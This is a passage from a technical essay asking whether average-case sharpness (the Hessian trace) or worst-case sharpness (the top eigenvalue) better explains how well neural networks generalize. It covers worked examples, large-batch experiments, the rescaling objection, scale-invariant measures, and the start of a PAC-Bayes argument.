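# Does the average width of a neural network's minimum, rather than its worst direction, govern generalization?

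## What flat minima are and why they were linked to generalization

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network fits its training data well and still fits it well after small changes to the weights. At a sharp minimum the fit is equally good, but small changes make it much worse. Since the 1990s researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima make fewer mistakes on new data. They have measured flatness mainly by how much the fit worsens on average under random changes to the weights, or by how much it worsens under the most damaging change of a given size.

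### Loss, minima and the generalization gap

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute an output, such as a label, from an input, such as an image. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If we picture the loss as the height of a surface over all possible weight settings, training ends at or near a low point, called a minimum.

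A network's error on new examples matters most in use, and researchers estimate it with a test set held out of training. The generalization gap is the loss or error on new data minus that on the training data. A classifier that makes no mistakes on its training images but mislabels 11% of new ones has a gap of 11 percentage points.

The puzzle is why large networks have such a small gap. Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of the model class, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data, and a network's capacity grows with its number of weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The network had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training photograph. It reached 100% accuracy on the training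 set and 85.75% on the test set without data augmentation or weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting. The researchers then retrained the network with random training labels. It again reached 100% on the training set but got only 9.78% of the test set right, about what guessing would give.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that training is not limited to a small, simple part of what the network could express. A class that simple could not have fitted the random labels, so the training error would have stayed high. The architecture and the number of weights were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference in the generalization gap.

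Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that a network of this size has many minima with zero training error, and that many of them generalize badly. An explanation therefore needs a property that differs between minima. Candidates include width and the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size. Sterkenburg and colleagues caution that, while classical theory has a theorem tying the simplicity of a model class to a small gap, they know of no comparable theorem for properties of a single trained model, so flatness needs its own argument.

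### Curvature in a bowl with two weights

Near a minimum the loss surface usually looks like a bowl, and two weights are enough to show how one describes its shape. Take a network with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(5w_1^2 + 8w_1w_2 + 5w_2^2\right),$$

which has its minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. Add 0.1 to both weights and the loss rises by 0.09. Add 0.1 to one and subtract 0.1 from the other, a move of the same length, and it rises by only 0.01. The bowl is a long valley, steep across and gentle along its floor.

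The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, here

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the bowl's principal directions: 9 across the valley and 1 along it. In each of these directions the loss rises by half the eigenvalue times the squared length of the move. (The squared length of both moves above is 0.02, which gives the 0.09 and the 0.01.)

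The top eigenvalue, 9, determines the most that a move of a given length can raise the loss. The trace, 10, determines the average increase. It is the sum of the eigenvalues and also the sum of the diagonal entries. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight raises the loss by 0.05 on average, which is half the trace times the variance of the noise. A round bowl with both eigenvalues equal to 6 is flatter than the long valley in its worst direction but less flat on average. In the bowl, the worst move of the same length raises the loss by 0.06, and the same random noise also raises it by 0.06 on average.

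*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the correspondence holds for networks of any size as long as the disturbance is small. The classifier in the random-label experiment has a Hessian with more than two trillion entries. Its trace is the sum of about 1.65 million curvatures, only one of which is the top eigenvalue, so the trace and the top eigenvalue can diverge far more than they can in the example.

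### The description-length argument

The case for flat minima began with an argument about how many bits it takes to describe a network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 1997. At a sharp minimum, the weights must be specified to many digits because a small rounding error ruins the fit, while at a flat minimum a few digits are enough. The principle of minimum description length prefers models that take fewer bits to describe, on the grounds that they can store fewer accidental details of the training set, so flat minima should overfit less.

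Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness using a box in weight space centred on the trained network. Half the box's width along each axis is the distance $\Delta w_{ij}$ that the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ can move, with all the other weights moving too, before the training error exceeds a tolerated level. The number of bits needed for the weights is then, up to a constant, $-\sum \log \Delta w_{ij}$. A weight that tolerates changes of 0.5 needs about 6.6 fewer bits than one that tolerates only 0.005. Their training method minimized the error plus a multiple of this bit count. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, ten ordinary networks had test error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that of the best possible rule, while ten networks trained with the new method came within 0.25 points of it. The task needs only one hidden unit, and the method left exactly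 one in use, so the improvement may be due as much to the smaller network as to a wider minimum.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explicitly assume that minima of the training error lie close to the weights that full knowledge of the data source would favour, and that those weights do not need high precision. Their method would fail on a task whose good solutions are all sharp. Besides a large box around the minimum, they required the permitted change in each weight to affect the output equally. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) restates this condition as equal flatness for each parameter. The volume of the low-loss region in a bowl depends on the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's quantity is neither the trace nor the top eigenvalue.

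The link between description length and generalization is also weak, because the length of a description depends on the code one picks, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress. Flatness has a similar problem. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can rescale the layers of a common type of network so that its Hessian changes while every output stays the same.

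Before the work on flat minima, Hinton and van Camp (1993) added Gaussian noise to a network's weights to limit the information in them, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Because this noise is random, its expected effect on the loss is an average over many directions rather than the effect of the worst one.

### Large batches and sharp minima

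Interest in the subject revived in 2016 because of a practical problem. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train on a large data set, estimates the slope at each step from a random batch of examples. Large batches give more accurate estimates and are easy to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they led to worse test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) looked for the reason in the shape of the minima.

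They trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. All runs used Adam, a variant of SGD, and continued until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy ended above 98% for every network at both batch sizes. With large batches, all six networks had lower test accuracy, and sharpness was 9 to 220 times higher.

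| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
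| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

(In this paper "generalization gap" means the difference between the two test accuracies, which is a different quantity from the gap between training and test.)

Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching for the small change to the weights that raised the training loss most. They let each weight move by up to 0.001 × (1 + its absolute value), used an optimizer to look for the highest loss within that box, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a small box, the result is related to the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. They also sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions, and was relatively flat in most other directions.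 Their worst-case search therefore measures the steepness of that small subspace.

A further experiment supports the idea that test accuracy depends on where training ends up. The researchers saved a small-batch network after each of 100 passes through the data, then continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few passes ended in sharp minima and had poor test accuracy. Later copies ended in flatter minima and did well on the test data. The researchers suggested that the noisy slope estimates from small batches push the weights out of narrow basins, while the more accurate estimates from large batches leave them there.

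But some results in the same paper fit poorly with the idea that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. When the training images were aggressively augmented with random shifts, rotations and reflections, large-batch training recovered the lost accuracy, and the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% with large batches and 89.82% with small ones. Yet the large-batch minimum was still sharp, with a measured sharpness of 469.

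Batch size affects the number of weight updates as well as the noise. A batch of 5,000 gives about a twentieth as many updates per pass through the data as a batch of 256, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that longer training closes the gap. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later work that used batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, without losing accuracy. That work raised the learning rate (the size of each step) in proportion to the batch size, increasing it gradually at the start of training.

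The finding that large batches lead to sharper minima and worse generalization does replicate. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports a top eigenvalue of 613 for a small image network trained with batches of 8,192, against 94 with batches of 32, and a gap between test and training loss of 0.399 against 0.229. But the relation between sharpness and generalization did not hold across optimizers. In a comparison of SGD with and without momentum, plain SGD had by far the highest top eigenvalue and the smallest gap. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also confirms that large batches find smaller-volume minima with lower test accuracy, but finds the opposite relation when the size of the training set varies. Changing the data changes the loss surface itself, so the original idea may not need to hold in that case. This objection does not apply to the optimizer comparison.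 Sharpness goes with poor generalization when batch size varies, which is weaker evidence for a general law than the table first suggests.

### Average or worst case: three claims

In 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues objected that the worst-case measure does not capture generalization. They proposed using an average-case measure, the expected rise in loss under random noise, together with the norm of the weights.

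The most modest claim is that average-case sharpness predicts generalization better than worst-case sharpness does, which could be true even if both predict it badly. A stronger claim is that average-case sharpness and a norm together explain generalization, so that a network low on both will have a small generalization gap. This second claim is closer to the 2017 position than the first.

The strongest claim is that average width alone, without the norm, governs generalization. Two networks with identical outputs but different average widths refute it for a given measure of width, and the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues produces such pairs for the plain trace. A defense of the claim therefore needs a measure that rescaling leaves unchanged, as well as a definition of "governs". Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated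 across models, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well. The weak hypothesis allows sharp models to generalize just as well, so it gives little support to the claim that width governs generalization.

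## How average-case and worst-case sharpness are defined, and how far they can disagree

Write $L(w)$ for the training loss of a network whose $d$ weights form the vector $w$, and $\delta$ for a disturbance added to those weights. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise in the loss when every entry of $\delta$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$:

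$$S_{\text{avg}}(w; s) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s^2 I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] - L(w).$$

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any disturbance of length at most $r$ can cause:

$$S_{\max}(w; r) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built the training method SAM around the second formula.

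A fair comparison needs disturbances of equal length. Random noise on $d$ weights has a typical length of $s\sqrt{d}$, which barely varies when $d$ is large (by about 2% for 1,000 weights), so it is natural to set $r^2 = s^2 d$. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, build this match into their definition by averaging over random directions of one fixed length. The worst case is then at least as large as the average, because a maximum is never smaller than a mean. The size of the gap depends on the shape of the loss surface.

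### Small disturbances: the trace and the top eigenvalue

For a small disturbance the loss is close to its second-order Taylor expansion,

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and $H$ is the Hessian.

Take the average case first. The noise has mean zero, so the gradient term averages to zero. The expected product of two different entries of $\delta$ is zero as well, while the expected square of each entry is $s^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

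$$S_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} = \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Since $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely, the third-order terms also cancel, and the error shrinks like $s^4$.

For the worst case, suppose that the network is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Split $\delta$ into components $c_1, \dots, c_d$ along the Hessian's eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. Then $\delta^\top H\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$, and the squares $c_i^2$ add up to at most $r^2$. The sum is largest when the whole length lies along the first eigenvector, so

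$$S_{\max} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\,\lambda_1.$$

This second result fails away from a minimum. The term $g^\top\delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient, where it equals $r\|g\|$. As $r$ shrinks, this term outweighs the curvature term, which is proportional to $r^2$, so worst-case sharpness becomes a measure of slope. The two terms are equal at about $r = 2\|g\|/\lambda_1$. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a top eigenvalue of 10, the slope matters more at any radius below 0.02. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that small-radius worst-case sharpness captures different properties of the loss surface depending on whether the network is close to a minimum. Average-case sharpness doesn't change in this way, because the gradient term averages to zero everywhere.

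The trace has a different weakness, because negative curvature subtracts from it. A point with curvatures of 100 and −100 has a trace of zero even though the loss curves steeply in both directions. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) reports a similar case in a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at the end of training on ImageNet. The negative eigenvalues had a total size of 0.434 in the paper's units and the positive ones 0.449, so the two nearly cancel in the trace.

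Large language models may be even further from a minimum. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian eigenvalues of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights on a public text collection. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which no minimum can have. The collection may not have been part of the model's training data, so the loss they analyzed may not have been exactly its training loss. Even so, the result is a reason to check that such a model is near a minimum before using the trace and the top eigenvalue to measure its sharpness.

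### Two minima that the measures rank in opposite order

For example, a loss with 1,000 weights might have two minima, A and B. Minimum A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999. Minimum B has a curvature of 1 in all 1,000 directions. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight, so its typical squared length is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. The worst-case disturbance has the same squared length.

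| | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum A | 109.99 | 100 | 0.55 | 500 |
| Minimum B | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

On average A is nine times flatter than B, and in the worst case B is a hundred times flatter than A. (A rise of 500 is far outside the range in which a second-order expansion describes a real loss. With disturbances a hundred times shorter, all four rises are 10,000 times smaller and the order is the same.)

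Average-case and worst-case sharpness differ here because a random disturbance spreads its length over all 1,000 directions, while the worst disturbance puts its entire length of 3.16 into A's steep direction. The random disturbance has a length of only about 0.1 along that direction, which raises the loss by 0.5. The other 999 directions together add 0.05, so the steep direction still accounts for 91% of A's average rise in loss.

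When the perturbation lengths match, the ratio of the worst rise to the average rise is $d\lambda_1/\mathrm{tr}(H)$. If no curvature is negative, this ratio lies between 1 and $d$, the number of weights. It is 909 at A and 1 at B.

Average-case and worst-case sharpness can differ by a large ratio and still rank networks in the same order. Suppose three networks have A's curvatures, curvatures twice as large, and curvatures five times as large. Their average rises are 0.55, 1.1 and 2.75, and their worst rises are 500, 1,000 and 2,500. Both measures put the networks in the same order, so both have the same rank correlation with test error, whatever the test errors are. A researcher can find out which measure is better only by comparing networks whose spectra differ in shape.

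### What the spectra of real networks look like

The Hessian of a large network is too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes only about as much computation as two gradients. The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector, repeats this multiplication, and uses the results to estimate how many eigenvalues lie near each value. Ghorbani and colleagues used it on image classifiers with up to tens of millions of weights and found that, for most of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In their smallest network, a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights, this means fewer than 50 eigenvalues were not close to zero.

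These few eigenvalues lie far from the rest. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern of most eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers in two families of image networks on several data sets. According to *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), earlier measurements had found that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes. Granziol and Juarev also found isolated outliers in a small language model, Pythia-160M, which they tested on its own training data.

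So real spectra look more like A than like B, but their small eigenvalues make up a larger share of the total. In A, the 999 small curvatures make up 9% of the trace. In a ResNet-32 trained without batch normalization (a common step that standardizes the signals inside a network), Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the total size of all eigenvalues. Each is negligible, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. Much of the effect of random noise on such a network therefore comes from directions that don't affect the top eigenvalue.

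How often average-case and worst-case sharpness rank networks differently depends on what varies between the networks. Batch normalization changes the shape of the spectrum by keeping the largest eigenvalues much closer to the bulk. Other changes act more like scaling all the eigenvalues together. Ghorbani and colleagues found that after a cut in the learning rate, the large eigenvalues of a ResNet-32 had shrunk substantially and the density of the spectrum was lower everywhere except in a tiny region around zero. Removing the network's shortcut connections also pulled all the eigenvalues towards zero.

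*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) gives another reason to expect agreement. It reports that the eigenvalues of trained networks approximately follow a power law, with the $k$-th largest proportional to $k^{-a}$ for some exponent $a$. If $a = 1$, the first 1,000 eigenvalues add up to about 7.5 times the largest. If networks shared the same exponent and the same number of eigenvalues following the law, the trace would be the same multiple of the top eigenvalue in all of them, and the two measures would rank them identically. Testing which measure better predicts generalization therefore requires networks with different exponents or with outliers that depart from the power law.

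### Radius, noise shape and the number of examples

The formulas with the trace and the top eigenvalue hold only for small disturbances, and "small" can be very small. Take a single weight with the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + 0.001\,(1 - \cos 100w),$$

a wide bowl with fine ripples on it. At the minimum $w = 0$ the curvature is 11, of which the bowl contributes 1 and the ripples 10. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 the curvature formula predicts an average rise of 0.055. The true value is 0.006, because the ripples can never add more than 0.002 to the loss, however sharply they bend.

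Granziol and Juarev prove the general fact behind the example. If we step a distance $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards along some direction, add the two rises in loss, and divide by $\varepsilon^2$, we get a weighted average of the curvature along that stretch, with the greatest weight at the centre. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so average-case sharpness at a finite radius is also an average of curvature over a neighbourhood, and it can rank networks differently from the trace at the centre.

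Whether networks have ripples of this kind is an empirical question, but the radius matters in practice. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, computed both measures in the zero-radius limit and at finite radii. The choice of radius typically affected how well sharpness explained generalization much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue did. A study that compares an average at one radius with a maximum at another may therefore mainly be comparing radii. Studies can address this by reporting sharpness over a range of radii, as *Lookbehind-SAM* (2023) does for worst-case sharpness at radii from 0.05 to 5.0.

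The shape of the allowed region can matter as much. Keskar and colleagues searched a box instead of a ball. A box around minimum A that lets every weight move by up to 0.1 in either direction has corners at a distance of $\sqrt{10}$, the same length as before. If A's steep direction is the axis of a single weight, that weight can move by only 0.1, and the worst rise anywhere in the box is 0.55, exactly the average-case value. If the steep direction instead spreads equally over all 1,000 weights, one corner of the box lies straight along it, and the worst rise is 500. A "worst case" over a box can therefore correspond to the trace, to the top eigenvalue or to something in between, depending on how the curvature is aligned with the individual weights' axes.

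The average is also easier to estimate reliably than the maximum. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but finding the maximum requires a search, which underestimates it if stopped early. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) used 100 uphill steps, moving the weights back into the ball whenever they left it. SAM saves time by taking a single uphill step along the gradient, but the loss at the end of that step differs from both measures. Wen and colleagues proved that, for a small radius, minimizing that loss exactly would favour minima with a low smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

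The last choice affects only the worst case. Foret and colleagues noticed that one can search for the worst disturbance separately on small groups of training examples and then average the results. They named the outcome m-sharpness, where $m$ is the number of examples in a group:

$$S_{\max}^{(m)}(w; r) = \mathbb{E}_{|B| = m}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L_B(w+\delta) - L_B(w)\Big].$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on group $B$, and each group has its own worst $\delta$. Some work instead uses $m$ for the number of groups, as Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. Grouping doesn't change average-case sharpness, because averaging over groups and over noise gives the same result in either order. For worst-case sharpness, smaller groups give the same or a higher value, because the disturbance is chosen separately for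 each group rather than once for all the examples.

At $m = 1$ the worst case can even turn into the trace. Take a network with one output $f$, the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and a perfect fit to every training example. The Hessian for a single example is then $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, a matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its top eigenvalue equals its trace. The average of these top eigenvalues over the training set is the average of the traces, which is the trace of the full Hessian. With two weights and two examples whose Hessians are

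$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the full Hessian is the identity matrix, with a top eigenvalue of 1 and a trace of 2. Searching on both examples together gives a worst rise of $r^2/2$. Searching on each one separately gives $r^2$, which is half of $r^2$ times the trace.

If the network does not fit each example exactly, the gradients of single examples can be large even where their average is zero. Luo and colleagues show that, at a minimum of the full loss, the expected length of the gradient on a group of $m$ examples is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(V)/m}$, which grows as $m$ shrinks. Here $V$ is the covariance of the single-example gradients. For the usual classification loss, $V$ is close to the Hessian near a minimum, so the trace in this bound is close to the Hessian's trace.

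Researchers usually measure worst-case sharpness on small groups of examples. If m-sharpness with a small $m$ predicts generalization well, the trace may explain that success rather than the top eigenvalue.

### The rescaling objection

Both measures share a more serious problem with rescaling, which Dinh and colleagues pointed out. It arises in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. So if we multiply all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$, the network gives the same output for every input and has the same generalization gap.

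The smallest example has one ReLU unit and two weights, $f(x) = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$. Train it on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ with the loss $\tfrac12(f - y)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly, and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has eigenvalues $0$ and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so its trace equals its top eigenvalue. Both are 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\ 0.1)$, although the two points define the same function.

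The same thing happens in any two-layer ReLU network. Rescaling divides the part of the Hessian that belongs to the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the part that belongs to the second layer by $\alpha^2$. The trace becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H_{11})}{\alpha^2} + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{22}),$$

which grows without limit as $\alpha$ becomes very large or very small, provided that both traces are positive. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as the largest diagonal entry, so it grows without limit as well. Replacing a maximum by an average gives no protection.

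Larger disturbances do not help either. In the two-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.010 on average at $(1, 1)$ and by 0.500 at $(10,\ 0.1)$. For the worst case, Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length is no greater than $r$. A disturbance of length at most $r$ can then set the whole layer to zero, so the network gives the same output for every input and its loss is high.

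Rescaling can make many directions steep at once, so averaging over directions does not necessarily dilute its effect. Dinh and colleagues prove this for deeper networks. Suppose the Hessian at a minimum has $k$ nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $n$ weights. Then, for any chosen value, there is an equivalent network with at least $k - n$ eigenvalues above it. In a deep network with one small layer, that can be nearly all of the nonzero eigenvalues.

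By the formula above, shifting weight between two layers can increase the trace without limit but cannot reduce it below $2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H_{11})\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{22})}$. In the example, this minimum is 2, reached at $(1, 1)$. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) says that rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large or small, which is too strong here. Arbitrarily flat versions do exist in networks that normalize their weights or signals, because multiplying the weights in front of a normalization step by any positive factor leaves the output unchanged. Making those weights ten times larger divides their curvatures by 100.

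Despite the objection, sharpness may still be useful for comparing networks produced by ordinary training, because they start from similar initial weights and nothing in the training pushes them towards $\alpha = 1{,}000$. But researchers usually vary weight decay, learning rate and batch size, which all affect the size of the weights. When the trace differs between two trained networks, part of the difference may therefore reflect only the scale of the weights, not what the networks compute.

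### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

The most widely used repair disturbs each weight in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, introduced it for the worst case under the name adaptive sharpness, and Andriushchenko and colleagues also give an average-case version. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the two definitions are

$$S_{\text{avg}}^{\text{ad}}(w; s) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s^2 w_i^2)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] - L(w),$$

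$$S_{\max}^{\text{ad}}(w; r) = \max_{\|\delta \odot |w|^{-1}\| \le r} L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

The proof of invariance is short. Let $c$ be a vector of positive factors that never changes the network's output, so that $L(v \odot c) = L(v)$ for all weights $v$. Consider the rescaled network $w \odot c$ with a disturbance $\delta$, and write $\delta = \delta' \odot c$. The limit on $\delta$ at the rescaled weights is $\|\delta \odot (|w| \odot c)^{-1}\| \le r$. The factors $c$ cancel, which leaves $\|\delta' \odot |w|^{-1}\| \le r$, the limit at the original weights. The loss is

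$$L(w \odot c + \delta' \odot c) = L((w + \delta') \odot c) = L(w + \delta').$$

Both networks therefore allow the same set of $\delta'$ and have the same loss for each one, so the maximum is the same. The average is also the same, because $\delta'_i$ has standard deviation $s|w_i|$.

For small disturbances, the adaptive measures depend on the trace and top eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian with entries $H_{ij}|w_i||w_j|$. In the two-weight example, every entry of this matrix is 1 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10,\ 0.1)$, so the adaptive trace and adaptive top eigenvalue are both 2 for each network.

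Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the main rescalings in modern image networks, including those involving normalization steps and attention layers, and found that adaptive sharpness is invariant to them (only approximately in networks that use a smooth relative of the ReLU). In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each $|w_i|$ for numerical stability, which makes the invariance inexact. They also count the box of Keskar and colleagues as a special case of adaptive sharpness, which overstates the similarity. The box's half-width is 0.001 × (1 + |w|), so for weights well below one the fixed 0.001 dominates. Moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(10,\ 0.1)$ still increases the largest rise in loss within the box about ninefold.

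Making the measures adaptive does not decide between average and worst case. If every weight in minima A and B has size 1, the adaptive measures equal the plain ones, and the average-case and worst-case rankings of A and B still disagree. But it does change what a claim about average width means, because the adaptive trace, $\sum_i H_{ii}w_i^2$, depends on the size of the weights as well as the curvature. A claim that adaptive average-case sharpness governs generalization "without the norm" therefore still involves the weights' magnitudes, since they are part of the measure.

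Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, combine curvature and weight size differently. They take a single layer, with weight matrix $w$ and rows $w_1, \dots, w_q$, and define

$$\kappa(w) = \sum_{j,k=1}^{q} \langle w_j, w_k\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{jk}),$$

where $H_{jk}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows $j$ and $k$. (Despite the name "relative flatness", a high value means a sharp minimum.) Multiplying the layer by $\alpha$ multiplies every inner product by $\alpha^2$ and divides every trace by $\alpha^2$, so the result stays the same. In the two-weight example $\kappa$ is 1 for either layer at both points.

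Relative flatness is an average-case measure because it uses traces, but it can disagree with adaptive sharpness. Suppose a layer has one row with weights $(1, 0)$, and the curvature is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The adaptive trace is 0 because the first weight has zero curvature and adaptive noise never moves a weight that is exactly zero. Relative flatness multiplies the row's squared length by the whole trace, which gives 1.

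The form of $\kappa$ comes from the fact that changing the layer's weights from $w$ to $w + wA$, for some matrix $A$, has the same effect on the output as changing the features that enter the layer from $\phi$ to $\phi + A\phi$. If the loss is flat in the weights, it therefore changes little when the features change slightly. Petzka and colleagues connect this to new data on the conditions that the training examples represent the data well and that the correct label stays the same under small changes in the features. For linear regression with squared loss, $\kappa$ reduces to a constant times the squared norm of the weights, which is the penalty used in ridge regression. The invariance fails only when single neurons in the layer that supplies the features are rescaled, and a preprocessing step removes this exception.

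A more ambitious fix uses the Fisher information matrix $G$, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues define sharpness as $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$ and prove that it is unchanged under any smooth change of the weights that preserves the function, which covers far more than rescaling. They acknowledge that the diagonal estimate of $G$ they use in experiments is only approximately invariant. The exact quantity also has a problem, because the Fisher matrix and the Hessian almost coincide near a minimum of the usual classification loss, as Luo and colleagues note. $G^{-1}H$ is then close to the identity matrix, so its trace is close to the number of weights at every minimum and cannot be used to tell which minima generalize.

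Adaptive sharpness is still sensitive to the network's confidence. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying the last layer by two makes it more confident without changing any of its decisions, so the test error stays the same. This is not a rescaling in the sense of Dinh and colleagues, because the outputs change, so the invariance proof does not cover it.

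Scaling up a classifier's weights can greatly reduce its measured sharpness without changing the class it assigns to any input. For a two-class model with one weight $w$, one training example with input 1, and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, the adaptive trace is $w^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The trace is 0.166 at $w = 5$ and 0.0045 at $w = 10$, so doubling the weight makes the model about 37 times flatter by this measure.

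Andriushchenko and colleagues divide a network's raw outputs by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss, a correction taken from earlier work. With two classes, raw outputs of 5 and 0 have a standard deviation of 2.5 and become 2 and 0. Outputs of 10 and 0 also become 2 and 0, so the difference in confidence disappears. The correction suits comparisons of test error, which depends only on which class the network picks. Test loss also depends on confidence, so if a study defines the generalization gap by loss, normalizing the outputs when measuring sharpness removes part of what the study is meant to explain.

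## The argument for average width from PAC-Bayes bounds

The theoretical case for average-case sharpness rests on PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected error of a randomly disturbed network on new data. Neyshabur and colleagues used such a bound to argue that sharpness matters as an average, and only together with the norm of the weights. Their argument has five steps:

1. The expected loss of the disturbed network on new data is at most its expected loss on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the disturbed network and a distribution over weights fixed in advance.
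2. If the noise is Gaussian, the expected training loss equals the ordinary training loss plus average-case sharpness, and the penalty depends on the norm of the weights.
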